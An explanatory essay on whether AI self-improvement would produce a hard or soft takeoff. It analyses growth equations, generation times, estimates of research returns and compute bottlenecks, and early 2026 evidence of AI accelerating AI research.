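For decades the speed of computers doubled about every two years, a trend loosely called Moore's Law. On a web page from 1996, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AIs as able as people took over the work of making computers faster. Suppose they need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year. The doublings after that take six months, three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 4, so computing speed goes to infinity after four years.

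The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a version of this argument in 1985, according to *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers calls the process a "speed explosion", to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion, because the AIs become faster without becoming more intelligent. Vinge would have called such AIs weakly superhuman.

On 18 September 1998 Hanson sent Yudkowsky's passage to the Extropians list, calling it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He could not tell whose thinking was supposed to shorten the doubling time. If everyone's thinking counted, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew. But for most of history hardware did not improve at all, and the tripling of humanity since 1930 had not shortened the doubling time correspondingly. If only hardware researchers' thinking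 counted, the doubling time should have shrunk in proportion to their numbers over the previous half-century. Hanson believed it had not, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan, added that the loop was already running, since engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. He saw no reason for the loop to be explosive instead of merely exponential.

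Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback. He agreed that "Recursive Moore's Law" was not a plausible scenario, because nobody had justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. This does not answer Hanson's objection, because a more elaborate scenario also needs some reason to think that more or better thinking shortens the next round enough.

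### The growth equation

Let I stand for an AI's capability and t for time in years. The simplest equation for the feedback loop is

dI/dt = k·I^p

where dI/dt is the rate at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how much faster a more capable AI improves. If one AI is twice as capable as another, it improves 1.4 times as fast when p is 0.5, twice as fast when p is 1 and four times as fast when p is 2.

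Suppose an AI starts at level 1, which we can call the human level, and k is 1 per year.

- **p = 0.5.** The solution is I = (1 + t/2)². The AI reaches level 4 after two years and level 36 after ten. It never stops improving, but its growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to 50% after two years and about 17% after ten.
- **p = 1.** The solution is I = e^t, which is exponential growth. Capability doubles about every eight months for as long as the equation holds, and reaches 22,000 after ten years.
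- **p = 2.** The solution is I = 1/(1 − t). The AI reaches level 2 after six months, level 10 after eleven months and level 1,000 about nine hours before the end of the year. When the year ends, the formula gives infinity.

The equation must stop describing the real system before its value becomes infinite, but it could still describe a very large rise until then.

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. Under Recursive Moore's Law, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so p = 2. (If the AIs benefit from each small speed-up immediately, rather than after a full doubling, growth reaches infinity after 2.9 years instead of four.) For any p above 1, growth reaches infinity on a definite date, which is 1/(p − 1) years away with these starting values.

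| Exponent p | Level after 6 months | Level after 5 years | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 12 | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | 1.65 | 148 | the same |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 1,024 (infinite after 10 years) | 0.93 times as long |
| 2 | 2.00 | (infinite after 1 year) | half as long |

After six months, the first three cases are too close together to distinguish with any realistic measurement, but after ten years one is at 36 and another is at infinity.

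Whether a takeoff is hard depends on k as well as on the exponent p. For capability to rise a thousandfold in a year, k must be about 61 if p is 0.5, about 7 if p is 1 and about 1 if p is 2. With p = 2 and k = 0.01, capability still goes to infinity, but it takes a century.

*Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong post, gives an example of a slow k. In the example, AI research begins in 2000 and in 2080 produces an AI as good at research as all the world's AI researchers together. The software then embodies 80 years of their work, and the AI adds another year's worth in its first year. The post converts this 1.25% growth to a doubling time of about 58 years (56 by exact arithmetic). The result depends heavily on measuring software quality in years of research. If researchers were doubling software quality every year by 2080, an AI that matched all of them would at first double it every year too.

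### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's equation

Chalmers stated Good's argument more carefully. He imagines a series of AIs in which each builds the next, starting with one more intelligent than any person. He argues that intelligence keeps rising along the series because an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the first AI is 10% more intelligent than its makers, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps, intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold, which Chalmers offers as an example of what superintelligence might require.

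The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each one takes a year, intelligence grows by 10% a year (the p = 1 case, with k about 0.095), and the hundredfold rise takes half a century. Chalmers adds a speed explosion, in which each machine is also twice as fast as its maker. If the first step then takes two years, infinitely many generations fit into four years. In his main argument, he claims only that superintelligence would follow within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable.

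Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. If the gains halved with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, like those of an AI below Yudkowsky's Transcend Point, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began. He thought this unlikely because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, and he compared Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports his thesis only briefly. The comparison with Turing is weak evidence, because Turing differed from the average person in training and interests as well as ability, and his success does not show that the fortieth generation of machines would find improvements as easily as the first.

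Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more general equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, defines optimization power as the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. When the AI does nearly all the work on itself, its own intelligence supplies the optimization power, and the shape of the curve depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves. Ben Hoffman works out three cases in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If it is inversely proportional to intelligence, the curve goes to infinity (p = 2). If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the added difficulty exactly cancels the greater ability, and the AI improves by the same amount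 every year (p = 0).

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reached much the same result with a version that includes the work of outside researchers. Growth was exponential when recalcitrance was constant, and settled to a steady rate when recalcitrance rose linearly.

One might expect recalcitrance to fall if a team of fixed size had been doubling a system's capability at regular intervals, because constant effort would be producing larger and larger gains. If the AI then took over from the team and its effort grew with its capability, p would be 2, as in Recursive Moore's Law. Bostrom mentions Moore's Law as a possible example of such increasing returns, but he also says, and Hoffman emphasises, that the chip industry has put more and more resources into sustaining it. If the industry's effort doubled each time the capability of its chips doubled, recalcitrance was constant and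 p was only 1.

*What is optimization power, formally?*, another LessWrong post, argues that Bostrom's equation has a more basic problem, because his book defines optimization power only through the rate of change and recalcitrance, which makes the definition empty. Benthall likewise found no units for any of the three quantities. If an AI improved faster than expected, one person could credit high optimization power and another low recalcitrance, and the equation would fit both accounts. To test it, researchers would need a separate measure of effort, such as hours of work or computing power used.

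### Whether the easiest gains come first

In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Hanson described the simplest picture of self-improvement as a single engineer trying to make itself 1% smarter. If that task stays equally hard, each round takes about 1% less time than the last, and infinitely many rounds take 101 times as long as the first. An engineer that needed a week for the first round would become infinitely intelligent in just under two years.

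Hanson thought self-improvement would get harder, because anyone looking for improvements makes the easy ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers become more productive with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen through the twentieth century without accelerating. The closest of his examples to AI was chip design. Computers had in effect been making engineers smarter for decades, but Moore's Law had not sped up because, he said, the design tasks had also got harder.

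Hanson's point is probably right, but growth can still accelerate even if the easy gains come first, depending on how quickly the difficulty rises. *Why AI may not foom* sorts all possible improvements so that the best value comes first, then divides them into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. An AI that has completed a tier works twice as fast on the next one. If each tier is also twice as hard as the last, every tier takes the same time, and growth is exponential.

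Suppose each tier doubles the AI's research speed, but the next tier is 50% harder. Each tier then takes three-quarters as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many tiers take four years in total. Self-improvement can therefore accelerate without limit even though each gain is harder than the one before. If each tier is instead three times as hard as the last, each takes 50% longer, and the tenth alone takes about 38 years. The dispute about diminishing returns is therefore about how fast difficulty grows relative to the AI's speed, and neither Hanson's examples from schools and factories nor Chalmers's example of Turing establishes that rate for AI.

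### The keyhole

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared a person who puts a fixed sum into bonds with one who uses the returns to buy more bonds. The first person's wealth grows linearly and the second's grows exponentially. An AI that rewrites itself would similarly reinvest its gains, and he argued that the process should either die out quickly or "go FOOM". Only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would prevent both outcomes, and he thought an AI was unlikely to pass through this "soft takeoff keyhole". He did not literally expect the process to reach infinity in a finite time. But if Moore's Law was exponential when people did the research, he thought it would be very odd for it to stay exponential when the improving computers did it.

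Yudkowsky's argument improves on his 1998 claim that growth curves are either flat or sharp. Exponential growth does look like a coincidence if it requires difficulty to double exactly each time capability doubles. But a soft takeoff doesn't have to be exponential, and exponential growth can be fast or slow. *Why AI may not foom* points out that Yudkowsky's own equation was an ordinary exponential, like those for bank balances and rabbit populations, and that people cope with such growth.

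If a soft takeoff is one in which capability takes between one year and a hundred years to rise a thousandfold, the growth equation gives the values of k that would produce it. They run from about 0.6 to 61 when p is 0.5, from 0.07 to 7 when p is 1, and from 0.01 to 1 when p is 2. In each case the largest value is a hundred times the smallest. A soft takeoff therefore requires roughly the right pace, but not a finely tuned law of diminishing returns. The range is narrow only if k could plausibly vary by many more factors of ten than that.

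Yudkowsky's argument is stronger as a claim about the end of the process. With p = 2 and k = 0.1, an AI takes nine years to rise from level 1 to level 10, then less than eleven months to reach level 100, and it passes all higher levels in the last five weeks. People would have years of warning in such a takeoff, but the last part would be as sudden as anything he described.

Phil Goetz, one of the blog's readers, called the keyhole the most important and controversial claim in the argument. He thought the intuition behind it was convincing only if the whole process contained no negative feedback, which he found unlikely. Negative feedback here means an effect that slows growth more as growth proceeds. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, and offered one himself from human affairs, where bureaucracies grow and get in the way whenever times are good. He argued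 that an AI would not have that problem, because it comes from human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and that an AI could presumably remove any other such mechanism it found.

The growing burden of repairs could make self-improvement level off. As a program grows, each change is more likely to break something else, so the AI spends more of its effort on repairs. If repairs reduce its yearly progress by I²/100, the equation dI/dt = I becomes dI/dt = I − I²/100. At level 1, repairs take up only 1% of the AI's progress, too little to notice. At level 50 they take up half, and at level 100 they take up all of it, so growth stops. The AI needs between four and five years to reach level 50 and about as long again to reach 99, so its growth neither dies out at once nor continues without limit. Perhaps a clever AI could reorganise its code and avoid the repairs, as Yudkowsky supposed, but that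 is a claim about engineering, and the feedback loop does not guarantee it.

Yudkowsky had said that real life contained too many jumps and bottlenecks for anyone to predict a hard takeoff mathematically. A commenter called Phil, probably Goetz again, asked how he could then rule out one that took six months. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers don't need to know exactly where an asteroid will go to estimate how small a target it must pass through to hit the Earth. That is a fair answer in principle, but astronomers have a good idea of how widely an asteroid's path might vary, and nobody had a comparable estimate for k or p.

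### Generation time

The growth equation also assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, an AI must finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) showed how much this delay matters. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time.

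With p = 2 and k = 1, the smooth equation gives infinite capability after one year. If the AI instead improves only once a year, at the end of the year, and its capability I rises by I² each time, then capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, because the number by which capability multiplies each year keeps growing. Yet capability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of steps have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. The curve therefore has no vertical asymptote, meaning a date at which it would rise past every finite level as it approached.

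A shorter loop brings the AI closer to the smooth curve but doesn't change this. If the AI improves once a month and gains I²/12 each time, it reaches about level 7 after twelve months, when the smooth equation gives infinity. Six months later it reaches nearly six million.

A vertical asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Generations of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on do this, because they add up to 4 years. Generations of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. A thousand of them take about seven and a half years, a million take about fourteen, and the total eventually passes any number of years.

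Ord proves that a process made of such steps has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over the generations. The size of the gains hardly matters, because adding 1 point per generation is enough if the generation times shrink fast enough, and even enormous gains are not enough if they don't. Recursive Moore's Law therefore goes to infinity because its doublings take less and less time, and it would still do so if each generation brought a much smaller gain.

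Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to design, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work, but Ord expects the gains from doing only that to run out soon.

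If a doubling under Recursive Moore's Law could never take less than one month, the first five doublings would last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, bringing speed to 32 times its starting value after almost four years. Speed would then grow exponentially, doubling every month and increasing about four thousandfold a year. This would still be a hard takeoff, even though speed would never become infinite.

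Ord's theorem rules out a vertical asymptote in most realistic models, but it doesn't show that a takeoff would be soft. He says he is not sure anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. His result is more useful for showing what to measure, and he suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns against reading too much into a rising growth rate. If some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never reach infinity by continuing that pattern.

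Even without delays, growth can be faster than exponential and have no asymptote. Ord's example is dI/dt = I·log I, which might apply if AI researchers multiplied and each became slightly more productive as their community grew. Ord later discovered that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred this form for much the same reasons. Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

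### Ceilings

In the basic equation, diminishing returns alone never stop growth entirely. Even with p = −1, so that an AI twice as capable improves only half as fast, capability rises roughly as the square root of time and eventually passes any level. Ord notes that this is a by-product of using a simple power of I, and that growth can easily level off in other equations. Capability levels off only if it has a ceiling, or if something like the repairs above eventually cancels the system's progress.

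Ord lists several possible ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, where writers on takeoff sometimes assume it would end. The best possible silicon chips might fall far short of what physics allows, and so might the best possible neural networks. The available training data might lack what an AI needs to learn some skills. Self-improvement might also stall much earlier because of limitations in the AI that began it.

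Benthall examined how far an AI could improve one important ability, prediction, by rewriting itself. He considered an idealised AI that starts with some beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and uses data to update them by the rules of probability. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can intelligently improve its starting beliefs only by learning from data, and to get more data it must interact with the world. He concluded that an AI cannot improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, and that worry about an intelligence explosion is therefore misplaced.

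The limits he describes are real, but he does not show that they are close. No actual system comes near perfect calculation on hard problems, so better approximations could bring large gains before accuracy reached its limit. An AI might also use its existing data much better than people do. His argument is stronger against an AI that thinks in isolation than against one that can buy chips and run experiments, and he admits that how hard it is to get hardware and data depends on the AI's surroundings.

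The speed of a takeoff depends more on how high the limit on AI capability is than on whether a limit exists. A limit slightly above the human level would prevent a hard takeoff, but one a million times higher would have no effect until the takeoff was over.

### The same history in different units

Everything so far has taken the numbers on the capability scale for granted. Suppose that dI/dt = k·I², so that capability goes to infinity, and define a new score J = 1 − 1/I. Whenever I rises, J rises too, so both scores rank all systems in the same order. By the chain rule of calculus, the rate of change of J is the rate of change of I divided by I²:

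dJ/dt = (1/I²) × k·I² = k

J therefore climbs at the steady rate k towards a ceiling of 1. With k = 1 per year, the same AI has these scores:

| Time in years | I | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

A graph of I would show an explosion and a graph of J would show a straight line that ends at a maximum, even though both describe the same machine doing the same things on the same days.

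Both scores can be natural. Let I be the average number of tasks an AI attempts for each one it fails. An AI that fails every second task has I = 2, and one that fails every tenth has I = 10. J is then the share of tasks it gets right, which is 50% and 90% in these two cases. When I becomes infinite, the AI has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord uses a very similar example and compares it to a black hole, where an early mathematical description gave an infinity at the edge that turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

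Other changes of scale preserve a vertical asymptote. Taking the logarithm of I turns exponential growth into a straight line, but an infinite I still has an infinite logarithm. Ord shows that if two scales go to infinity together, a curve has a vertical asymptote on both or on neither. Growth can still be faster than exponential on one scale and not on the other. Chess programs, for instance, have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

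This weakens arguments on both sides. Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He proposed using only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough, but those intuitions are too vague for us to choose between a scale and its logarithm.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad rightly argues that anyone who predicts accelerating growth must specify the quantity that will grow, and he chooses general intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of his case reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and concludes that intelligence must have grown more slowly, since computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. That may well be true, but it is hard to say what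 "33 million times more intelligent" would mean.

The date on which an AI first does something does not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose an AI first matches good human researchers in March, and in June it first does in a day what used to take all of them a year. The gap is three months on any scale. A hard takeoff can therefore be stated as a claim about such dates, without units of intelligence. The exponent p does require units, so an argument that relies on p must first choose a quantity that has units of its own.

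Several recent models use the efficiency of AI software for this purpose. This measure has a clear meaning, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, though none of them is any cleverer. Ord remarks that such a model describes an efficiency explosion and not, strictly, an intelligence explosion. It does let people estimate the exponent p from records of past research, usually by estimating r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many of them get twice as much done, then p = 2 − 1/r. An r of 2 gives p = 1.5 and growth that accelerates towards infinity, an r of 1 gives p = 1 and exponential growth, and an r of 0.5 gives p = 0 and the same improvement every year.

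## What research effort and computing power have yielded so far

Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how much further improvement each gain makes possible. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds.

He illustrated the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction levels off. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the level would have doubled every tenth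 of a second at the same average. A return barely above 1 can therefore produce slow or rapid growth, depending on the generation time, which Ord later emphasised.

Yudkowsky described three positions on the return for AI:

- **Well below 1.** Most problems need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance, so the gain from an amount of work grows only as its logarithm. A thousand units of work then bring a gain of 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises the total to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
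- **Slightly above 1.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI speeds it up gradually as it takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, who thought the economy might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- **Far above 1.** An AI can reinvest its gains within days by rewriting its code or getting more computers. This is Yudkowsky's own hard takeoff.

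His evidence for the last position came largely from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to the brain do not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but thought a longer analysis led to about the same conclusion. Brain size gives similar evidence. A modern human brain is about three times as large as that of *Australopithecus*, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would probably have stopped enlarging it if the extra tissue had brought little benefit.

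This evidence counts against the most pessimistic view of returns, but it is a poor guide to the strength of the loop in AI. Nobody has a unit of measurement that shows the two evolutionary steps to be equally large. A change that is hard for natural selection may be easy for an engineer, or the reverse. Any species that studies its own evolution must come from a line whose brains kept improving, even if such lines are very rare, and Yudkowsky himself discussed this bias. Most importantly, people do not redesign their own brains, as he had pointed out in 1998. He wanted people to write down their assumed return curves so that some could be refuted with historical evidence. Economists have since tried to do this for AI software.

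### How the returns exponent works

Economists usually measure the return on research by estimating r, the number of times software quality (mostly meaning efficiency) doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. With r = 1.2, twice as many researchers have 1.78 times as much work to do, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. With r = 0.7, they have 2.69 times as much work to do, so each doubling takes about 35% more time.

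The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for efficiency to rise about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 2.7 months |

Even with r = 0.7, efficiency rises about thirtyfold in the first ten months, before the slowdown becomes obvious.

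The one-month starting point comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. The computing power used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expected millions within a few years. It guessed that if such copies could do all of AI research, the doubling time might fall to a month or two. This guess about the starting pace is separate from any estimate of r.

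### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought's roughest example covers computer algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which Forethought advises treating with particular caution.

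For image recognition, Forethought used an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. The computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

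Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, compares several later estimates with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). They include two from Ho and Whitfill, whose 2025 essay for Epoch AI argued that the data and assumptions behind the debate were less reliable than most people realised. Another is by Davidson and Houlden of Forethought.

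| Estimate | Kind of software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, used by Forethought | image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

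Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below 1. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because three of the five are for computer vision.

Forethought adjusted the historical estimates of r in both directions. It thought r might be up to twice as high once it counted improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps twice as high again once it counted new abilities as well as lower costs, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered this guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because computing power had grown throughout the period and researchers may have needed that growth to find better software. These adjustments rest on judgement, and they are larger than the difference between most of the estimates and 1.

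What counts as effort matters just as much. Tadepalli divides a yearly efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by a growth rate of 0.86 for staff at leading AI companies, and gets an r of 1.07. (These are continuous growth rates, so 0.86 means that staff numbers multiply by about 2.4 each year.) He also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, which would give an r of more than 4. Counting the computing power spent on experiments as part of the effort would give 0.8.

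The efficiency figure is at least as uncertain. Tadepalli averages four sources, giving half the weight to the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. That source alone would give an r of about 1.4. Two sources on training efficiency would each give a little over 1, and the fourth would give about 0.1. The fourth comes from a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on the scale of training.

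If such gains stop when computing power stops growing, a takeoff based on software alone would end almost at once. But many innovations that work at today's scale may still be undiscovered. Tadepalli's method makes this disagreement hard to see, because he averages the four rates before simulating the uncertainty, and hardly any of his simulations use a rate near the lowest one.

### More researchers or better ones

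To include new abilities in r, Forethought had to put them on the same scale as efficiency gains. It counted a new ability as a doubling of software if it raised the AIs' total output of thinking as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This is the one-dimensional model again, since it assumes that enough copies of a weaker AI can replace a better one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

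Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, AIs need less and less computing power for their own tasks, but the tasks that still need people slow the rest of the research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if both have returns above 1.

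His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. He then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the ranges he thought the evidence supported, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for identifying which inputs matter most. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

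Tadepalli's separation is an improvement, but his model still treats quality and cost as interchangeable within each task. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it would treat an AI with far better research judgement than any person's as only more efficient.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Even a large number of AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, σ is the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per researcher. If σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. If σ is above 1, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other.

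In a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight, useful research effort is

(½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where C is computing power and L is research labour, both measured relative to today. Let ρ be −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. If labour rises a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed, L^ρ is 0.25. The average of 1 and 0.25 is about 0.63, and raising it to the power −5 gives about 10. A thousand times as much labour therefore produces only ten times as much useful research.

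| σ | Research effort with 5 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 2.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2.58 | 2.7 | 330 | unlimited |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson discusses the case of ρ = −0.2, where unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress about thirtyfold. Such a limit would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after a burst of progress. For example, suppose efficiency has been doubling every six months, and research effort suddenly rises 32-fold and stays there. The next doubling takes about six days. If r is 1.2, each further doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, so at constant effort it also takes 1.78 times as long. Efficiency rises 64-fold in a little over seven months, and the doubling after that takes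 six months again.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing power in the ordinary way, but −0.10 when they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the second estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 0.

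The answers differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at nearly the size of the largest models became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power as its price fell, as buyers do when they can replace an expensive input with a cheap one. Experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast, but companies spent a growing share on them too, which suggests that they could not do without such experiments.

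The data cannot show which description is better. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

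The historical evidence is also mixed. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, so if research effort and computing power were strong complements, one of them should have become a severe limit by now. This is a good argument against a low elasticity of substitution (σ) between research effort and raw computing power. It is much weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, because each one now needs more computing power too.

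Forethought describes several ways AIs might need fewer large experiments. They could catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run once its result is clear, or predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But small experiments can mislead if an idea works only at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains depended on scale.

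In 2026 Tadepalli used a central value of 0.61 for σ, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This is lower than Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58, partly because they use σ for different kinds of substitution. Tadepalli's σ describes how well the AI labour that chips supply can replace human researchers across different research tasks. He notes that no direct estimate of this quantity exists, and he took his central value from a model of the wider economy.

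### How much AI speeds up AI research

By 2026 AI was already doing part of the research at AI companies, which gave them evidence beyond historical data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that in mid-August the company's coding agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June the agents had worked less than the people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the tenth who used it most used more than $7,000.

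These figures measure how much OpenAI's researchers use AI, not how much faster their research goes. An agent can run for hours on work that turns out to be useless. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown significantly as well. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, and that computing power may become a more important limit as other limits ease.

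METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked about the speed-up more directly in a survey published in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The reported increase in the value of the work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR itself gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures.

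Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this made each researcher more than twice as productive (Kwa 2026). In one common formula, for example, if coding accounts for a third of research, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the cube root of eight, which is two. His argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

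Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because experiments take as long as before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers must work about five times as fast for overall progress to double, and interprets another group's model as requiring about eight times. The formula above gives about five when σ is 0.83 and 2.7 when σ is 2.58, which is not very different. Speed-ups of the present size therefore reveal little about how severely experiments would limit progress with a thousand times as much labour.

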